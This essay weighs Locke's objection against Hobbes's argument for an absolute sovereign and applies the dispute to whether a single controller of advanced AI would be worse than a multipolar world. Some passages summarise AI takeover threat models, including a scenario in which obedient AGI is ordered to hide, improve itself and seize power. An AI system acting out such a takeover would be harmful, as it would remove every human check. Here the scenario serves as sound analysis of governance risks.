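# Could a sovereign over dangerous AI be worse than anarchy? Locke's objection to Hobbes, restated

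## The Hobbesian case for one controller of dangerous AI, and the objection to it

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) and John Locke (1632–1704) were English philosophers who disagreed about how much power people should give a government. Both began from the state of nature, in which people have no common authority to judge between them. Hobbes, writing just after the English civil wars, thought this condition was so bad that people are better off accepting a ruler with unlimited power to escape it. Locke, whose reply appeared in 1689, held that such a ruler is more dangerous than the neighbours he protects people from. A similar disagreement now exists about artificial intelligence. Some people who expect AI to be dangerous in many hands want one authority to control it, while others fear what that authority would do.

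A sovereign is the person or body with final power in a territory, subject to no higher earthly judge. Anarchy is the absence of a common power over the parties, whether people, firms or states, and it need not mean disorder.

### Hobbes's argument

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes starts from the premise that people are roughly equal. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but no one is strong or clever enough to be safe, since the weakest can still kill the strongest by a plot or with the help of allies. People so evenly matched have equal hopes of getting what they want, and when two of them want something only one can have, they become enemies. Each then has reason to distrust the other. Hobbes calls this distrust "diffidence" and thinks the sensible response is anticipation, in which a man masters everyone he can, by force or trickery, until he sees no power left that could endanger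 him. Because a few people enjoy conquest for its own sake, even the modest, who would gladly stay within their own bounds, cannot survive for long by defence alone.

For Hobbes, people are at war for as long as they have no assurance of peace, even when nobody is fighting. He compares war to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. People farm, build and trade little in such a time because they can't count on keeping the proceeds, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

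Hobbes thinks the rational way out is for each person to give up his right to do whatever he likes, provided that others do the same. But whoever disarms first exposes himself to attack, and a promise to disarm gives little assurance while nobody can punish a breach. In the second part of *Leviathan*, Hobbes rejects several lesser remedies. A small alliance gives no security, because a slight addition to the other side is enough to defeat it. A large multitude gives none either if every member follows his own judgement, and allies who accept a single command for one war fall out once the enemy has gone. So everyone must confer all their power and strength on one man or one assembly. They make this agreement with each other, not with the ruler, so he has promised nothing and cannot be in breach. He commands the army, settles disputes, lays down the rules of property and decides which doctrines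 people may teach. Hobbes also recognises a more direct way to gain sovereignty, in which a conqueror spares the defeated on condition that they obey him.

### The same reasoning applied to AI

Hobbes's argument changes little when we replace his men with laboratories or governments that have dangerous AI. In his August 2024 essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway*, the AI safety researcher Seth Herd supposes that engineers have learned to make AI obey. He thinks the first systems with general human-level ability (AGI) will then probably take orders from whoever runs the project, because people in charge like power and because obedience looks easier to build than good values. Those people could use their lead to stop everyone else from building AGI, which is known as a pivotal act. Herd doubts that they would succeed or even try, since sabotaging rival projects might escalate to nuclear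 war. In his scenario, obedient AGI therefore spreads, and sooner or later someone who has it orders it to hide, improve itself, devise new weapons and take over.

Herd likens this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. His version has a growing number of players, who play only once. Playing once matters most, because in a repeated game the threat of punishment in the next round can deter betrayal, but there is no next round if the first strike wins outright. This is the same diffidence and anticipation that Hobbes described, but with more powerful weapons.

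Herd does not recommend a tyrant. He thinks a handful of governments with such systems might coexist for a while, as nine nuclear powers have so far, but not indefinitely. He hopes the first people to hold superhuman AI will declare a moratorium on further development, enforce it with their own systems and share the benefits widely. But anyone able to enforce a moratorium on every government and firm already has what Hobbes meant by final power, even if they use it kindly.

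Readers of *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway* saw a tension in it. If the first attacker wins outright, a pivotal act can't be very hard. But if a pivotal act is too hard, the first attacker can't keep its advantage, because others will go on building AI. One reply was that even a winning move can be difficult and bloody, and that the worst of the contenders may be the one who makes it. This situation differs from Hobbes's state of nature, where people need a contract because none of them can win permanently. If one party can, the war may end without a contract, through conquest, Hobbes's shorter route to sovereignty, and the survivors will be ruled by whoever struck first.

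In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Samuel Hammond reads Hobbes's case for a sovereign as an argument about negative externalities, the harms that one person's actions impose on others. The more a technology empowers individuals, the more ways they have to clash, and societies where people living side by side do each other a lot of harm tend to have either civil conflict or draconian enforcement. Hammond expects governments to be tempted by totalitarian control once they see AI as a threat to their sovereignty. He seems to accept much of Hobbes's account of the problem but not his solution. He wants liberal democracies to rebuild their institutions instead, as a third way between anarchy and an "AI Leviathan".

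In late 2026 nobody holds the position that Hobbes gave to the sovereign. The world is multipolar, meaning that several independent laboratories and states hold frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, and no one controls them all. According to *Against Coercion* (2026), some industry leaders have proposed slowing down when safety testing falls behind, without asking for a complete freeze, while military and political leaders speed up deployment in a "classic Hobbesian trap", reasoning that if they do not build it first, their adversaries will. Costs push towards fewer holders. *All Watched Over*, an essay from July 2026, notes that data centres keep getting larger and that the few parties able to afford them may capture all the economic value. Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field, would raise the stakes again, but experts do not agree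 that any system has reached it.

### The objection

Locke thought Hobbes's bargain was absurd. He compared it to taking care to avoid polecats and foxes but feeling safe in the jaws of lions. The objection has six steps when restated for a ruler who commands advanced AI.

1. People without a common power face many dangers, each of them limited.
2. An unlimited ruler is one danger, with everyone's force behind it.
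3. Nothing guarantees that his will is better than other people's.
4. What restrained past rulers was their need of cooperation, the existence of rivals and the chance that subjects would leave.
5. An AI-backed sovereign could remove all three restraints.
6. So he may be a worse danger than the one he cures.

The first three steps are Locke's own. The others update his argument by assuming an AI-backed sovereign, a human ruler or small group whose force, administration and production depend on AI systems that obey it. Earlier despots needed soldiers, tax collectors and farmers to cooperate more or less willingly, but an AI-backed sovereign might not.

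In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, said he expects AI to surpass the best humans at some point, perhaps within a few years, in the skills that win political power: designing weapons, controlling military systems, persuasion, political strategy and cyber operations. He thinks a tiny group, or one person, could then have extreme control over how those systems work and whom they serve. This is a forecast, and it isn't enough to support step 5. A ruler might no longer need soldiers but still depend on miners and engineers, or he might need nobody at home but still face an armed rival abroad. Each of the three restraints could fail at a different time, or not at all.

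Step 4 is a claim about history, and someone could deny it by giving custom, religion or conscience more of the credit. Step 1 is a bigger problem for Locke's side. Locke could assume that private dangers have limits, because a robber with a sword can kill only so many people. If Herd is right about what a single holder of obedient AGI could do, those limits are gone, and private individuals have become more dangerous along with rulers. AI therefore strengthens the objection only if it adds more to the danger from a ruler than to the danger from everybody else.

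Hobbes and Locke also judge governments by different tests. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) measures present-day AI governance against five theories of political legitimacy. Chung and Schiff read Hobbes as asking mainly whether a sovereign can enforce the law and keep order, and Locke as requiring general laws that people can know in advance and the protection of life, liberty and property. Their subject is algorithms in welfare offices and police departments, but the contrast also applies to a ruler with an army of machines. Constant surveillance and tireless enforcement would help such a ruler meet Hobbes's test better than any king has, but would not help him meet Locke's.

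### Which ruler, and over whom

A monopoly over dangerous AI within one country differs from a worldwide monopoly. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against a race to superintelligence, shows how a state pursuing a worldwide monopoly could create one at home. To win the race, the state would have to get past three barriers in turn: war with another great power, loss of control over the AI, and concentration of power at home. The third remains even if the AI does exactly what its owners want, because whoever commands it upsets the balance among the state's institutions and could come to dominate a country that entered the race to avoid foreign rule.

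A domestic ruler of this kind still has foreign powers to fear, and his subjects may still have somewhere to go, but a global ruler would face neither check. Hobbes never claimed to need a global ruler. He saw that kings live in a state of nature with each other, in the posture of gladiators, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. Yet he denied that this produces the misery of individual anarchy, because kings still uphold the industry of their subjects. He therefore thought anarchy among states was bearable. Anyone who wants a single world controller of AI must add a premise that is not in *Leviathan*: that AI makes anarchy among states as ruinous as Hobbes thought it was among persons.

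Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has described future AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre. *All Watched Over* asks whether that country's ruler is the company that owns the data centre or the AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse list takeover by a misaligned AI, one whose aims differ from those of the people it should serve, and takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as separate challenges. They reject the view that solving the first settles everything else. The objection to Hobbes depends on this distinction, because a sovereign can rule through AI only if the AI obeys. As engineers get better at making AI follow orders, people have less reason to fear the AI itself and more reason to ask who controls it.

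### Three meanings of "worse than anarchy"

Step 6 can mean three things, and people who agree on one of them may well disagree on the others.

A ruler may be worse than anarchy on average or in the worst case. The average comparison weighs what each person who might plausibly come to power would do by the chance of getting that person, then compares the result with life under anarchy. The worst-case comparison sets the most terrible ruler against the most terrible anarchy, however unlikely either is. These comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose that anarchy yields a life worth 40 or 60 points with equal chance, and that a sovereign yields 80 points nine times in ten and nothing the tenth time. The sovereign is better on average, by 72 points to 50, but worse in the worst case, by 0 to 40. A cautious person could therefore choose anarchy and a gambler the sovereign, even if they agreed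 on every figure.

Lastly, the sovereign may be worse than anarchy because nobody can remove him. Even a mild ruler may do more harm than a severe anarchy if his rule lasts much longer. If people have a fixed chance p each year of escaping a bad condition, it lasts 1/p years on average, and the expected total harm is the yearly harm divided by p. An anarchy that does 10 points of harm a year and has a 5 per cent chance of ending each year lasts 20 years on average and does 200 points of harm. A tyranny that does only 2 points of harm a year but has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending each year lasts 1,000 years on average and does 2,000 points of harm.

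The objection's premises support some of these meanings more strongly than others. Step 2 bears on the worst case, because it puts everyone's force under a single will. Step 3 bears only weakly on the average, because a ruler's will is not worse merely because nothing guarantees that it is better. Steps 4 and 5 bear mainly on permanence, since subjects who can withhold their labour, appeal to a rival or leave have some means of ending bad rule. Permanence can also count against anarchy, because if anarchy among holders of dangerous AI ended in human extinction, nobody could undo that, and p would be zero.

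MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about permanence, and want to prevent an "extreme and hard-to-reverse concentration of power". Their proposals in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* contradict the Hobbesian advice. They would spread data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keep frontier AI available to many parties within and across borders. They think agreements to share power after AGI arrives are feasible only if people work on them before AI sets off a rapid acceleration of technology, while the parties still have something to bargain with.

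## Locke's argument that absolute monarchy is worse than the state of nature

Without defending anarchy, Locke argued that an absolute ruler leaves people exposed to the kind of danger they hoped to escape and takes away their means of dealing with it. Such a ruler holds arbitrary power, which he can use at will because no standing law, judge or force can stop him. *Second Treatise of Government* gives four independent reasons for thinking such a ruler worse than none. They concern the lack of a judge, the disarming of the subjects, the ruler's character, and the danger of putting many people's strength under one will. The line about polecats and lions, often quoted as Locke's whole case, is only part of it.

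### The inconveniences of the state of nature

In Locke's state of nature, people are free and equal but bound by a law of nature, which he thinks anyone can discover by reason. It forbids them to harm one another in their "life, health, liberty, or possessions". Since nobody is in charge, everybody has the right to enforce it. A man may punish whoever injures him, severely enough that the offender ends up worse off for the offence, and bystanders may help him.

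Locke grants in section 13 that people judge badly in their own cases. They go easy on themselves and their friends, and anger makes them too harsh with others. Later he adds that the state of nature lacks a settled law that everyone accepts, an impartial judge, and often the force to carry out a just sentence. He calls it a condition "full of fears and continual dangers" and thinks people soon leave it. So he agrees with Hobbes that government is the remedy, but he points out that "absolute monarchs are but men". If people are too partial to judge their own cases, it makes little sense to put one of them in command of a multitude and still let him judge his own. An absolute monarch also answers to nobody, while a private man who judges wrongly must at least answer to the rest of mankind.

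Locke also distinguishes the state of nature from the state of war, which Hobbes treats as the same condition. People who lack a common judge are in the state of nature, but they are at war only when one of them uses force against another without right. Such force can also start a war where there is a judge. People can therefore live in peace without a government or be at war with the one they have.

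### A king with no judge above him

Locke holds that people belong to the same civil society only if they share a law and a court with authority to settle their disputes. Sections 90 and 91 apply this test to an absolute king. He both makes and carries out the laws, so a subject he injures has nobody to appeal to. He is therefore still in the state of nature with everyone under him, just as he is with foreigners, whether his title is Czar or Grand Seignior (the Ottoman sultan). Locke concludes that absolute monarchy isn't a form of civil government at all.

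This does not yet show that absolute monarchy is worse than the state of nature. The king and a subject have no judge between them, but any two subjects do. Among 100,000 people without a government, nearly 5 billion pairs could quarrel with no judge to settle the matter. If one of them becomes king and sets up courts for the rest, only 99,999 such pairs remain, each made up of the king and one subject. By this count, absolute monarchy ends almost all of the state of nature. A Hobbesian could accept Locke's definition of civil society and still think the bargain excellent. Locke has to show that the king's relation to his subjects does more harm than his courts prevent among them.

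### The animals that "labour and drudge"

In section 93, Locke grants that absolute monarchies have laws and judges to restrain violence between subjects, and he says everyone thinks this protection necessary. He doubts only that it comes from love of mankind. Any man who loves his own power, profit or greatness will naturally stop his subjects from hurting each other, as an owner would with animals that "labour and drudge only for his pleasure and advantage". The owner looks after them because he loves himself and the profit they bring him.

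The comparison is insulting, but Locke concedes that even a selfish king has a dependable reason to keep order, so his subjects need not rely on his kindness. An owner stops his animals from harming each other because he bears the loss, but this reason protects them much less from the owner himself. A farmer who keeps the fox out of the hen-house may still eat the hens. A ruler who could do without his subjects' labour would also lose this reason to protect them. In section 163 Locke returns to the image and says that people whose prince has a separate interest from theirs are not a society of rational creatures but "an herd of inferior creatures".

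Locke then asks what protects subjects from their ruler. He says the flatterers of absolute kings reply that merely asking about safety deserves death. They want laws between one subject and another, but none over the ruler. Locke thinks they have this backwards, since the person who can do the most harm needs the most restraint. Their view implies that people leaving the state of nature agreed to put everyone under laws except one man, who kept his natural liberty and gained more power, with no fear of punishment. Locke says this supposes people are foolish enough to guard against polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions".

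A polecat is a small relative of the weasel that kills poultry, and a person can trap it or chase it away. A lion does far more damage, and its victim can't fight it off, even if it is no more vicious than the polecat. The evidence that kings are like lions has to come from Locke's other arguments, because the comparison itself doesn't provide any.

### The disarmed subject

Locke finds a "woful difference" between the ordinary state of nature and life under an absolute prince. In the state of nature, a man can judge for himself whether he has been wronged and defend himself as well as he can. The prince's subject may do neither, and if the prince takes his land, he has no court to appeal to. He also faces a ruler corrupted by flattery and armed with power. In section 137 Locke adds that people who submitted to such a ruler would "have disarmed themselves, and armed him, to make a prey of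 them".

He infers that nobody ever meant to make this bargain, because no rational creature changes his condition in order to be worse off. He also thinks nobody could make it, because people are God's workmanship. They have no right to destroy themselves, so they cannot give that right to a king. This second argument is about legitimacy and depends on Locke's theology. A reader who rejects it can still accept that the disarmed subject is worse off.

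In sections 17 and 18, Locke goes further and argues that people may treat a bid for absolute power as an attack before it has hurt anyone. If a thief uses force to get a man into his power, the man may lawfully kill him, even if the thief wanted only his money, because the man has no reason to think the thief would stop there. Locke compares freedom to a fence that protects everything else a person has, and he assumes that anyone who takes away a person's freedom wants to take the rest too.

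This is a harsh rule for acting under uncertainty. Some thieves want only the purse, and some people who seek unlimited power may sincerely want to keep the peace. The reason to ignore these possibilities is that a victim who trusts the wrong person may not live to correct the mistake. But Locke applies the rule to someone who seeks power over others without their consent. Hobbes's sovereign holds power by agreement, even if fear produced the agreement, so the rule applies to him only if Locke is right that nobody can consent to arbitrary power.

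### Character and succession

In section 92 Locke rejects the idea that absolute power "purifies men's blood". Someone who would have been insolent and violent in the woods of America would probably be no better on a throne, where he could use learning and religion to justify what he did and the sword to silence anyone who questioned it. Locke cites history in general and a recent account of Ceylon. This evidence is thin because he doesn't compare Ceylon with a well-run absolute monarchy or with a people who had no government.

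In this passage, Locke claims only that absolute power does not make a man better. Elsewhere he suggests that it makes him worse, through flattery, impunity and the temptation to exempt himself from his own laws. His main comparison, between absolute monarchy and the state of nature, needs only the first claim. Even that claim conflicts with some modern theories that a ruler becomes gentler as his power becomes more secure.

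Locke says the English let their wisest princes act outside the law because they could see that these princes were working for the public good. But their successors claimed the same freedom as a right and used it for themselves. Locke therefore repeats the saying that the reigns of good princes are the most dangerous to their people's liberties. People who accept absolute monarchy because they trust the present king are also accepting his successors. Suppose, for illustration, that each new king has a 10 per cent chance of being a tyrant, whatever his predecessor was like. The chance of at least one tyrant among seven kings is then 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent.

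### One man with 100,000 at his command

In section 137, Locke argues that a person is much worse off exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 than to that of 100,000 men who each act alone. His reason is that the commander's force is "100,000 times stronger", but nobody can be sure that his will is better than other men's.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of people are predatory. Then 100,000 separate people include about 1,000 predators. If holding power neither improves nor corrupts people, a ruler drawn at random from the same population has a 1 per cent chance of being predatory, so the expected share of predators is the same in both cases.

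Suppose also that each private predator attacks one person a year. Any ruler, good or bad, stops these attacks, but a predatory ruler has enough force to attack everybody. If nobody can resist anyone, anarchy produces about 1,000 victims a year. The ruler produces none in 99 cases out of 100 and 100,000 in the other, which also averages 1,000. Each person's own risk is 1 per cent either way. So the ruler's greater force does not, by itself, make him worse than anarchy on average.

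| Invented example | 100,000 separate people | One ruler over 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average victims a year if nobody can resist | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average victims a year if people repel nine in ten private attacks | 100 | 1,000 |
| Victims in a very bad year, with the same resistance | a little over 100 | 100,000 |

The two situations differ in how correlated the risks are. Private predators decide separately, so their number hardly varies, and among 100,000 people it will almost always fall between 900 and 1,100. Under a ruler, everyone is safe or in danger together. Losing 1 per cent of its people threatens a society's survival much less than a 1 per cent chance of losing them all at once.

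A ruler is also harder to resist than private attackers. If people can repel nine in ten private attacks but none of the ruler's, anarchy produces only 100 victims a year, while the ruler still produces 1,000 on average. Resistance to the ruler fails partly because his attacks are correlated. A man attacked by a robber can call on neighbours who aren't under attack, and Locke gives them a right to help. When the ruler is the attacker, the neighbours are either his victims too or working for him.

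That last possibility reveals a gap in the argument, because Locke assumes that the 100,000 will obey. If 99 per cent of them are decent, a predatory ruler has to get them to do things they would not otherwise do.

### Is anarchy mild enough for the argument to work?

The example favours Locke partly because it assumes that the same proportion of people are dangerous with or without a government. Hobbes denied this because he thought that, without a government, fear drives even modest people to strike first.

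Four quantities make the disagreement easier to see. Let *a* be the share of people who attack someone in a given year of anarchy, and *q* the share of those attacks that the victims repel. Let *p* be the chance that the ruler is predatory, and *s* the share of his attacks that his subjects defeat or escape. Each person's yearly risk is then *a*(1 − *q*) under anarchy and *p*(1 − *s*) under the ruler. In the worked example, *a* and *p* are equal and *s* is zero, so anarchy is safer if people can repel any private attacks. Hobbes would say that *a* is much larger than *p*. If fear turns 30 per cent of people into attackers and victims still repel nine attacks in ten, the risk is 3 per cent under anarchy and still 1 per cent under the ruler, which makes absolute monarchy three times safer.

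Some of Locke's own remarks help Hobbes. He says that where there is no authority to decide between people, the smallest difference is apt to end in war (section 21). He also says that offenders often resist punishment by force, which makes punishing them dangerous (section 126), and that a man with right on his side usually has only his own strength, which isn't enough to defend him (section 136). Yet in section 137, to show how much people would lose by submitting to an absolute ruler, he says that in the state of nature they were "upon equal terms of force", even against many attackers acting together, though it is hard to see how one man could be on equal terms with a group.

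These passages can be reconciled only if the risk under anarchy lies between the risk under a limited government and the risk under an absolute one. Locke needs the state of nature to be bad enough that people want a government, but mild enough that they would still prefer it to an absolute king. That is possible, but he doesn't measure the three risks to show that it is true.

He is also inconsistent about how far subjects can resist. In section 208 he compares one or a few oppressed men who fight a settled government to a madman trying to overturn it. But in section 224 he says that when a whole people is mistreated, a chance to throw off the burden "seldom delays long to offer itself". He also notes that people have often left their rulers and founded new commonwealths. So *s* was above zero for the rulers he knew.

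Locke's most careful statement, in section 225, allows for this. He says that once a government no longer serves its purpose, its ancient names and forms are "much worse, than the state of nature, or pure anarchy". The inconveniences are "all as great and as near, but the remedy farther off and more difficult". Here he claims only that bad government does as much harm as anarchy, and that it is worse because it is harder to end.

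An AI-backed sovereign would strengthen this argument to the extent that AI brought *s* close to zero. But in Seth Herd's scenario, the first holder of obedient AGI to strike wins outright, so *q* would also be close to zero, which favours Hobbes.

Counting victims leaves out the harm done by fear, which in Hobbes's account keeps people poor even in years with little fighting. A ruler who ended that fear would do them a great service even if he sometimes robbed them. Locke replies, in effect, that some kinds of peace are not worth having. Ulysses and his companions had peace in the cave of Polyphemus, the Cyclops who was eating them, as long as they did not resist.

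### A government that people can remove

Locke wanted a government that would supply the missing judge without becoming a new danger. It must rule by laws that are announced in advance and are the same for "the favourite at court, and the country man at plough". It may tax people only with their consent, given by the majority or its representatives. In section 143 he says that those who make the laws should not also carry them out, because they would be tempted to exempt themselves. He prefers an assembly whose members disperse after passing a law and have to live under it.

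Locke is close to Hobbes in not wanting to divide the government's force. In section 148 he says that putting the force of the commonwealth in separate hands is "almost impracticable" and would sooner or later cause disorder and ruin.

Locke even accepts absolute command where the purpose requires it. A sergeant may order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, and a general may hang him for deserting his post, but neither may take a penny of his money, because the army's survival depends only on his obedience. Someone who wanted a strong authority over a dangerous technology could cite this passage, as long as the authority's power was limited to what the danger required.

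The remaining difficulty is how to hold a ruler to such a limit. Locke sees government as a trustee that holds power for a purpose. If it plainly neglects or opposes that purpose, the power returns to the people, who may place it where they like (section 149). The ruler will often deny that he has broken the trust, and then there is "no judge on earth" to settle the matter. Locke says that the people may then "appeal to heaven", by which he means fight (section 168). He takes the idea from the biblical story of Jephthah, who called on God to judge between Israel and the Ammonites and then led out his army.

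Critics said that a right to resist tyranny would lead to constant rebellion. Locke answers that people put up with serious mistakes and many bad laws, and rise only after a "long train of abuses" has shown them where their rulers are heading. He adds that rulers who know this have a reason to behave. The right also covers preventing tyranny. In section 220, Locke calls it mockery to tell people that they may look after their liberty once their chains are on. If a tyranny could never be overthrown, only the right to prevent it would be useful.

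But people may have the right to resist without the strength to do so. Locke's assembly has no army, and if the prince uses his soldiers to stop it from meeting, only the people are left to oppose him. Locke knew that they might lose, and he says the conquered may have to repeat their appeal to heaven for generations.

### Whom Locke was answering

Locke's declared opponent was Sir Robert Filmer, a royalist who held that kings inherit a fatherly authority that God first gave Adam. The first of the *Two Treatises* refutes Filmer, and the second begins by summarising the result. Locke explains in the preface that he would not have attacked a man long dead if the clergy had not preached his doctrine.

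Scholars disagree about whether Locke was also answering Hobbes. The preface names Hobbes only in the title of one of Filmer's books, and the word "Leviathan" appears once, in a remark about majority decisions. But Locke's complaint in section 19 that "some men have confounded" the state of nature with the state of war fits Hobbes well. So does the polecats passage, which describes people who agree to leave the state of nature and exempt one man from the laws. Hobbes's sovereign gets his power from an agreement that does not bind him, whereas Filmer's kings inherit theirs without any agreement.

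Waldmann (2021), in *John Locke as a reader of Thomas Hobbes's Leviathan*, reopened the question with a newly discovered memoir of Locke from the papers of Pierre Des Maizeaux, a Huguenot journalist. In it, Locke's old friend James Tyrrell remembers him as a keen reader of *Leviathan* in his university days. Anstey finds the case for Tyrrell's authorship compelling, but thinks the memoir's derogatory claims about Locke and two physicians need testing. The memoir is good evidence that Locke knew Hobbes's book. It is weaker evidence that he was answering it in 1689, even if Tyrrell remembered correctly, because Locke was a student decades before he published the *Two Treatises*.

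Stanton and Stuart-Buttle (2024), in *Hobbes and Locke*, describe how admirers of the philosopher Leo Strauss quickly claimed the memoir as proof that Locke had concealed large debts to Hobbes. The historian Jeffrey Collins argues instead that Hobbes first drew Locke towards a theory of sovereignty, then repelled him as Locke came to see what that theory might mean for religious toleration.

Whether Locke's argument answers Hobbes matters more here than whether Locke meant it to. Stanton and Stuart-Buttle report a serious doubt that it does, which they credit to James Harris. In *De Cive*, an earlier book than *Leviathan*, Hobbes claimed that in a monarchy the king is the people, meaning that a crowd of individuals becomes a single body only when a sovereign acts for it. If so, there is no separate people who could entrust the king with power, decide that he has broken that trust and take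 the power back. Samuel Pufendorf, a German jurist of the time, saw the problem and tried to explain how a people forms and remains distinct from its ruler. Harris thinks that Locke had very little interest in the matter and almost no theory of the people. Locke does say that a society can outlive its government. But his remedy for tyranny requires the subjects to act together after their ruler has turned against them, and he never explains what would hold them together without that ruler.

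## Hobbes's replies to the fear of tyranny

Hobbes had heard the objection long before Locke made it. In *De Cive*, he describes critics who feared that a man with an absolute right to rule would "take all, spoil all, kill all". He gave six replies, in a note to that book and in several chapters of *Leviathan*, and also tried to explain why people fear tyranny so much.

### Civil war is worse

At the end of chapter 18, Hobbes concedes that subjects may look miserable, since someone with unlimited power can indulge his passions at their expense. He answers that human life always has some inconvenience, and that the worst a government can do "to the people in general is scarce sensible" beside the horrors of civil war. He says people miss this because their passions and self-love are "multiplying glasses" that make every small payment seem a great grievance. They lack the telescopes of moral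 and political science, which would show them the war their payments prevent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* finds two claims in this argument: almost any government is better than civil war, and every government except an absolute one tends to collapse into civil war. Someone who accepts the first claim but doubts the second has good reason to obey their current government and no reason to want an absolute one. The American philosopher Gregory Kavka took roughly this position in *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986). He rebuilt Hobbes's argument that people without a government have reason to set one up, but rejected the conclusion that it must be absolute.

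Hobbes's evidence that limited governments collapse comes mostly from England. He says the English would never have divided into armies if most of them had not first come to believe that the King, the Lords and the Commons shared the sovereign powers. He thinks the greatest objection to his view comes from practice, because critics can ask when subjects ever acknowledged a power as great as the one he describes. He replies that if people everywhere built their houses on sand, it would not follow that they ought to. This reply is fair, but it means he recommends absolute sovereignty mainly on theoretical grounds.

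Hobbes also compares the harms of government with those of civil war in a strong form and a weak one. In the strong form, the greatest harm any government can do is "scarce sensible" beside the miseries of civil war, so a single government that did as much harm as a civil war would refute him. In chapter 20 he says only that the lack of an unlimited power is "much worse" than the evils people imagine from having one, which could still be true if a few rulers were monstrous and most were not. Both forms concern harm to the people as a whole. A government can destroy a small minority while most of its subjects hardly notice, and a comparison of averages would barely reflect that harm.

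Hobbes also blames anarchy for all the harm done by civil war. Yet the two sides in the English civil wars were fighting over who would control a state. Unlimited sovereignty raises the stakes of such a fight, because each side has more to gain by winning and more to lose by losing. Hobbes could answer that nobody fights once the sovereign is secure. But while several contenders still have a chance, as the holders of frontier AI do now, the prospect of an absolute ruler may increase the risk of the war he wants to prevent.

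### A ruler is only as rich as his subjects

In chapter 19 Hobbes says that anyone who holds public power is also a private person with a family and friends, and that he usually puts his private interest before the public interest when they conflict. The public therefore does best where the two interests are closest, which Hobbes thinks is under a monarchy. A corrupt member of an assembly may gain more from treacherous advice, or even from a civil war, than from general prosperity, but a monarch's riches, power and honour "arise only from the riches, strength, and reputation of his subjects". If they are poor, despised or divided, he cannot defend himself against foreign enemies. Hobbes adds in chapter 30 that "it is a weak sovereign that has weak subjects". When rulers do take heavily from their subjects, he blames the subjects, whose unwillingness to pay for their own defence forces the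 ruler to take what he can in peacetime.

Locke granted much of this when he compared subjects to working animals, but he and Hobbes disagree about how far a selfish ruler's interest protects his subjects.

A king's interest in what his subjects produce protects them as a group much better than it protects any one of them. Suppose he takes a tenth of what each of his million subjects produces, and one of them has an estate worth 20 years of his own output. If the king seizes the estate and ruins the man for good, he gains 20 years of the man's output and loses tax worth only two years of it over the next 20 years. He could do this to any one subject, but people would stop working if he did it to everybody. Hobbes admits that a monarch may strip a subject of all he has to enrich a favourite or flatterer, and calls this a great and inevitable inconvenience. He answers only that assemblies do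 the same and have more favourites to enrich.

The ruler's interest does not protect people who produce nothing. Hobbes says in chapter 30 that the sovereign should provide for those who cannot work, and not leave them to private charity. But the reason he gives is moral, that neglecting the helpless is uncharitable, and he makes the sovereign answerable only to God for carrying out his duties. If machines did most of a country's work, most of its people would have to rely on this duty.

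Hobbes's reply therefore depends on his claim that a monarch's riches and power come only from his subjects. In 1651 a king had hardly any other source of either. Economists' later models of a ruler's motive to keep his subjects prosperous also assume that he lives off what they produce.

### Whoever can limit the sovereign is sovereign

People who fear an unlimited ruler might prefer to give him less power. Hobbes answers with a regress argument. In chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, he says that anyone who tries to reduce sovereign power "must subject himself to the power that can limit it", and that this power must be greater still. *De Cive* sets out the steps. If a ruler's power is limited, somebody must impose the limit, and whoever does so has more power than the ruler. That greater power is either unlimited or limited by an even greater one, and so on. The regress has to end, and whoever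 is at the end of it has unlimited power and is the real sovereign.

In chapter 29, Hobbes applies the argument to law. Putting the laws above the sovereign requires a judge who can punish him for breaking them. That judge is a new sovereign, who needs a third to punish him, "and so continually without end". Hobbes gives the example of Sparta, where the kings led the armies but the ephors, the magistrates who could limit them, held the sovereignty. He also considers citizens who agree on articles at a convention and then go home. Either someone keeps the power to punish those who break the articles, and so has absolute power, or nobody does, and the state of war returns.

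The argument assumes that powers form a hierarchy. They could also form a circle, in which A can block B, B can block C and C can block A, so that each is limited and nobody is at the top. Hobbes also treats the power to stop a ruler as if it were the power to command him. Someone who holds the only key to the armoury can prevent the king from starting a war but cannot start one himself. Constitutions that separate powers rely both on circular checks and on powers to block without commanding.

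Hobbes would reply that such arrangements do not last, because "powers divided mutually destroy each other". If one body commands the army and another raises the money, neither can act without the other, and a serious quarrel between them ends in war. He compares a government shared by a king and two other bodies to a man with another man growing out of each side. Hobbes may be right about some constitutions, but his claim is about how officials behave, and logic alone cannot establish it. A circle of powers is possible, so the regress argument works only if he is also right that limited governments tend to collapse.

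Hobbes's sovereign has unlimited rights, but *De Cive* says his power is still limited by the "strength and forces of the City it selfe". In Hobbes's day those forces were largely the subjects themselves. If AI systems supplied them instead, the ruler would have the same rights but could do far more. By the regress argument, anyone who could switch off the ruler's AI, or retrain it against his will, would be able to limit him and so would be the true sovereign.

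### Strength to protect and strength to oppress

In the note in *De Cive*, Hobbes also answers people who want a ruler strong enough to defend them but without an absolute right to command. He first asks why a prince would plunder everyone. The prince would have to want to as well as be able to, and he would gain nothing by it. He would also break the law of nature and perhaps an oath. Hobbes then grants that a prince may sometimes be wicked, and asks whether a smaller power would be any safer. A ruler needs a certain amount of strength to protect people from each other, and written limits on his authority don't make his army smaller. Whoever has enough strength to protect everyone "wants not sufficiency to oppresse all", where "wants" means "lacks".

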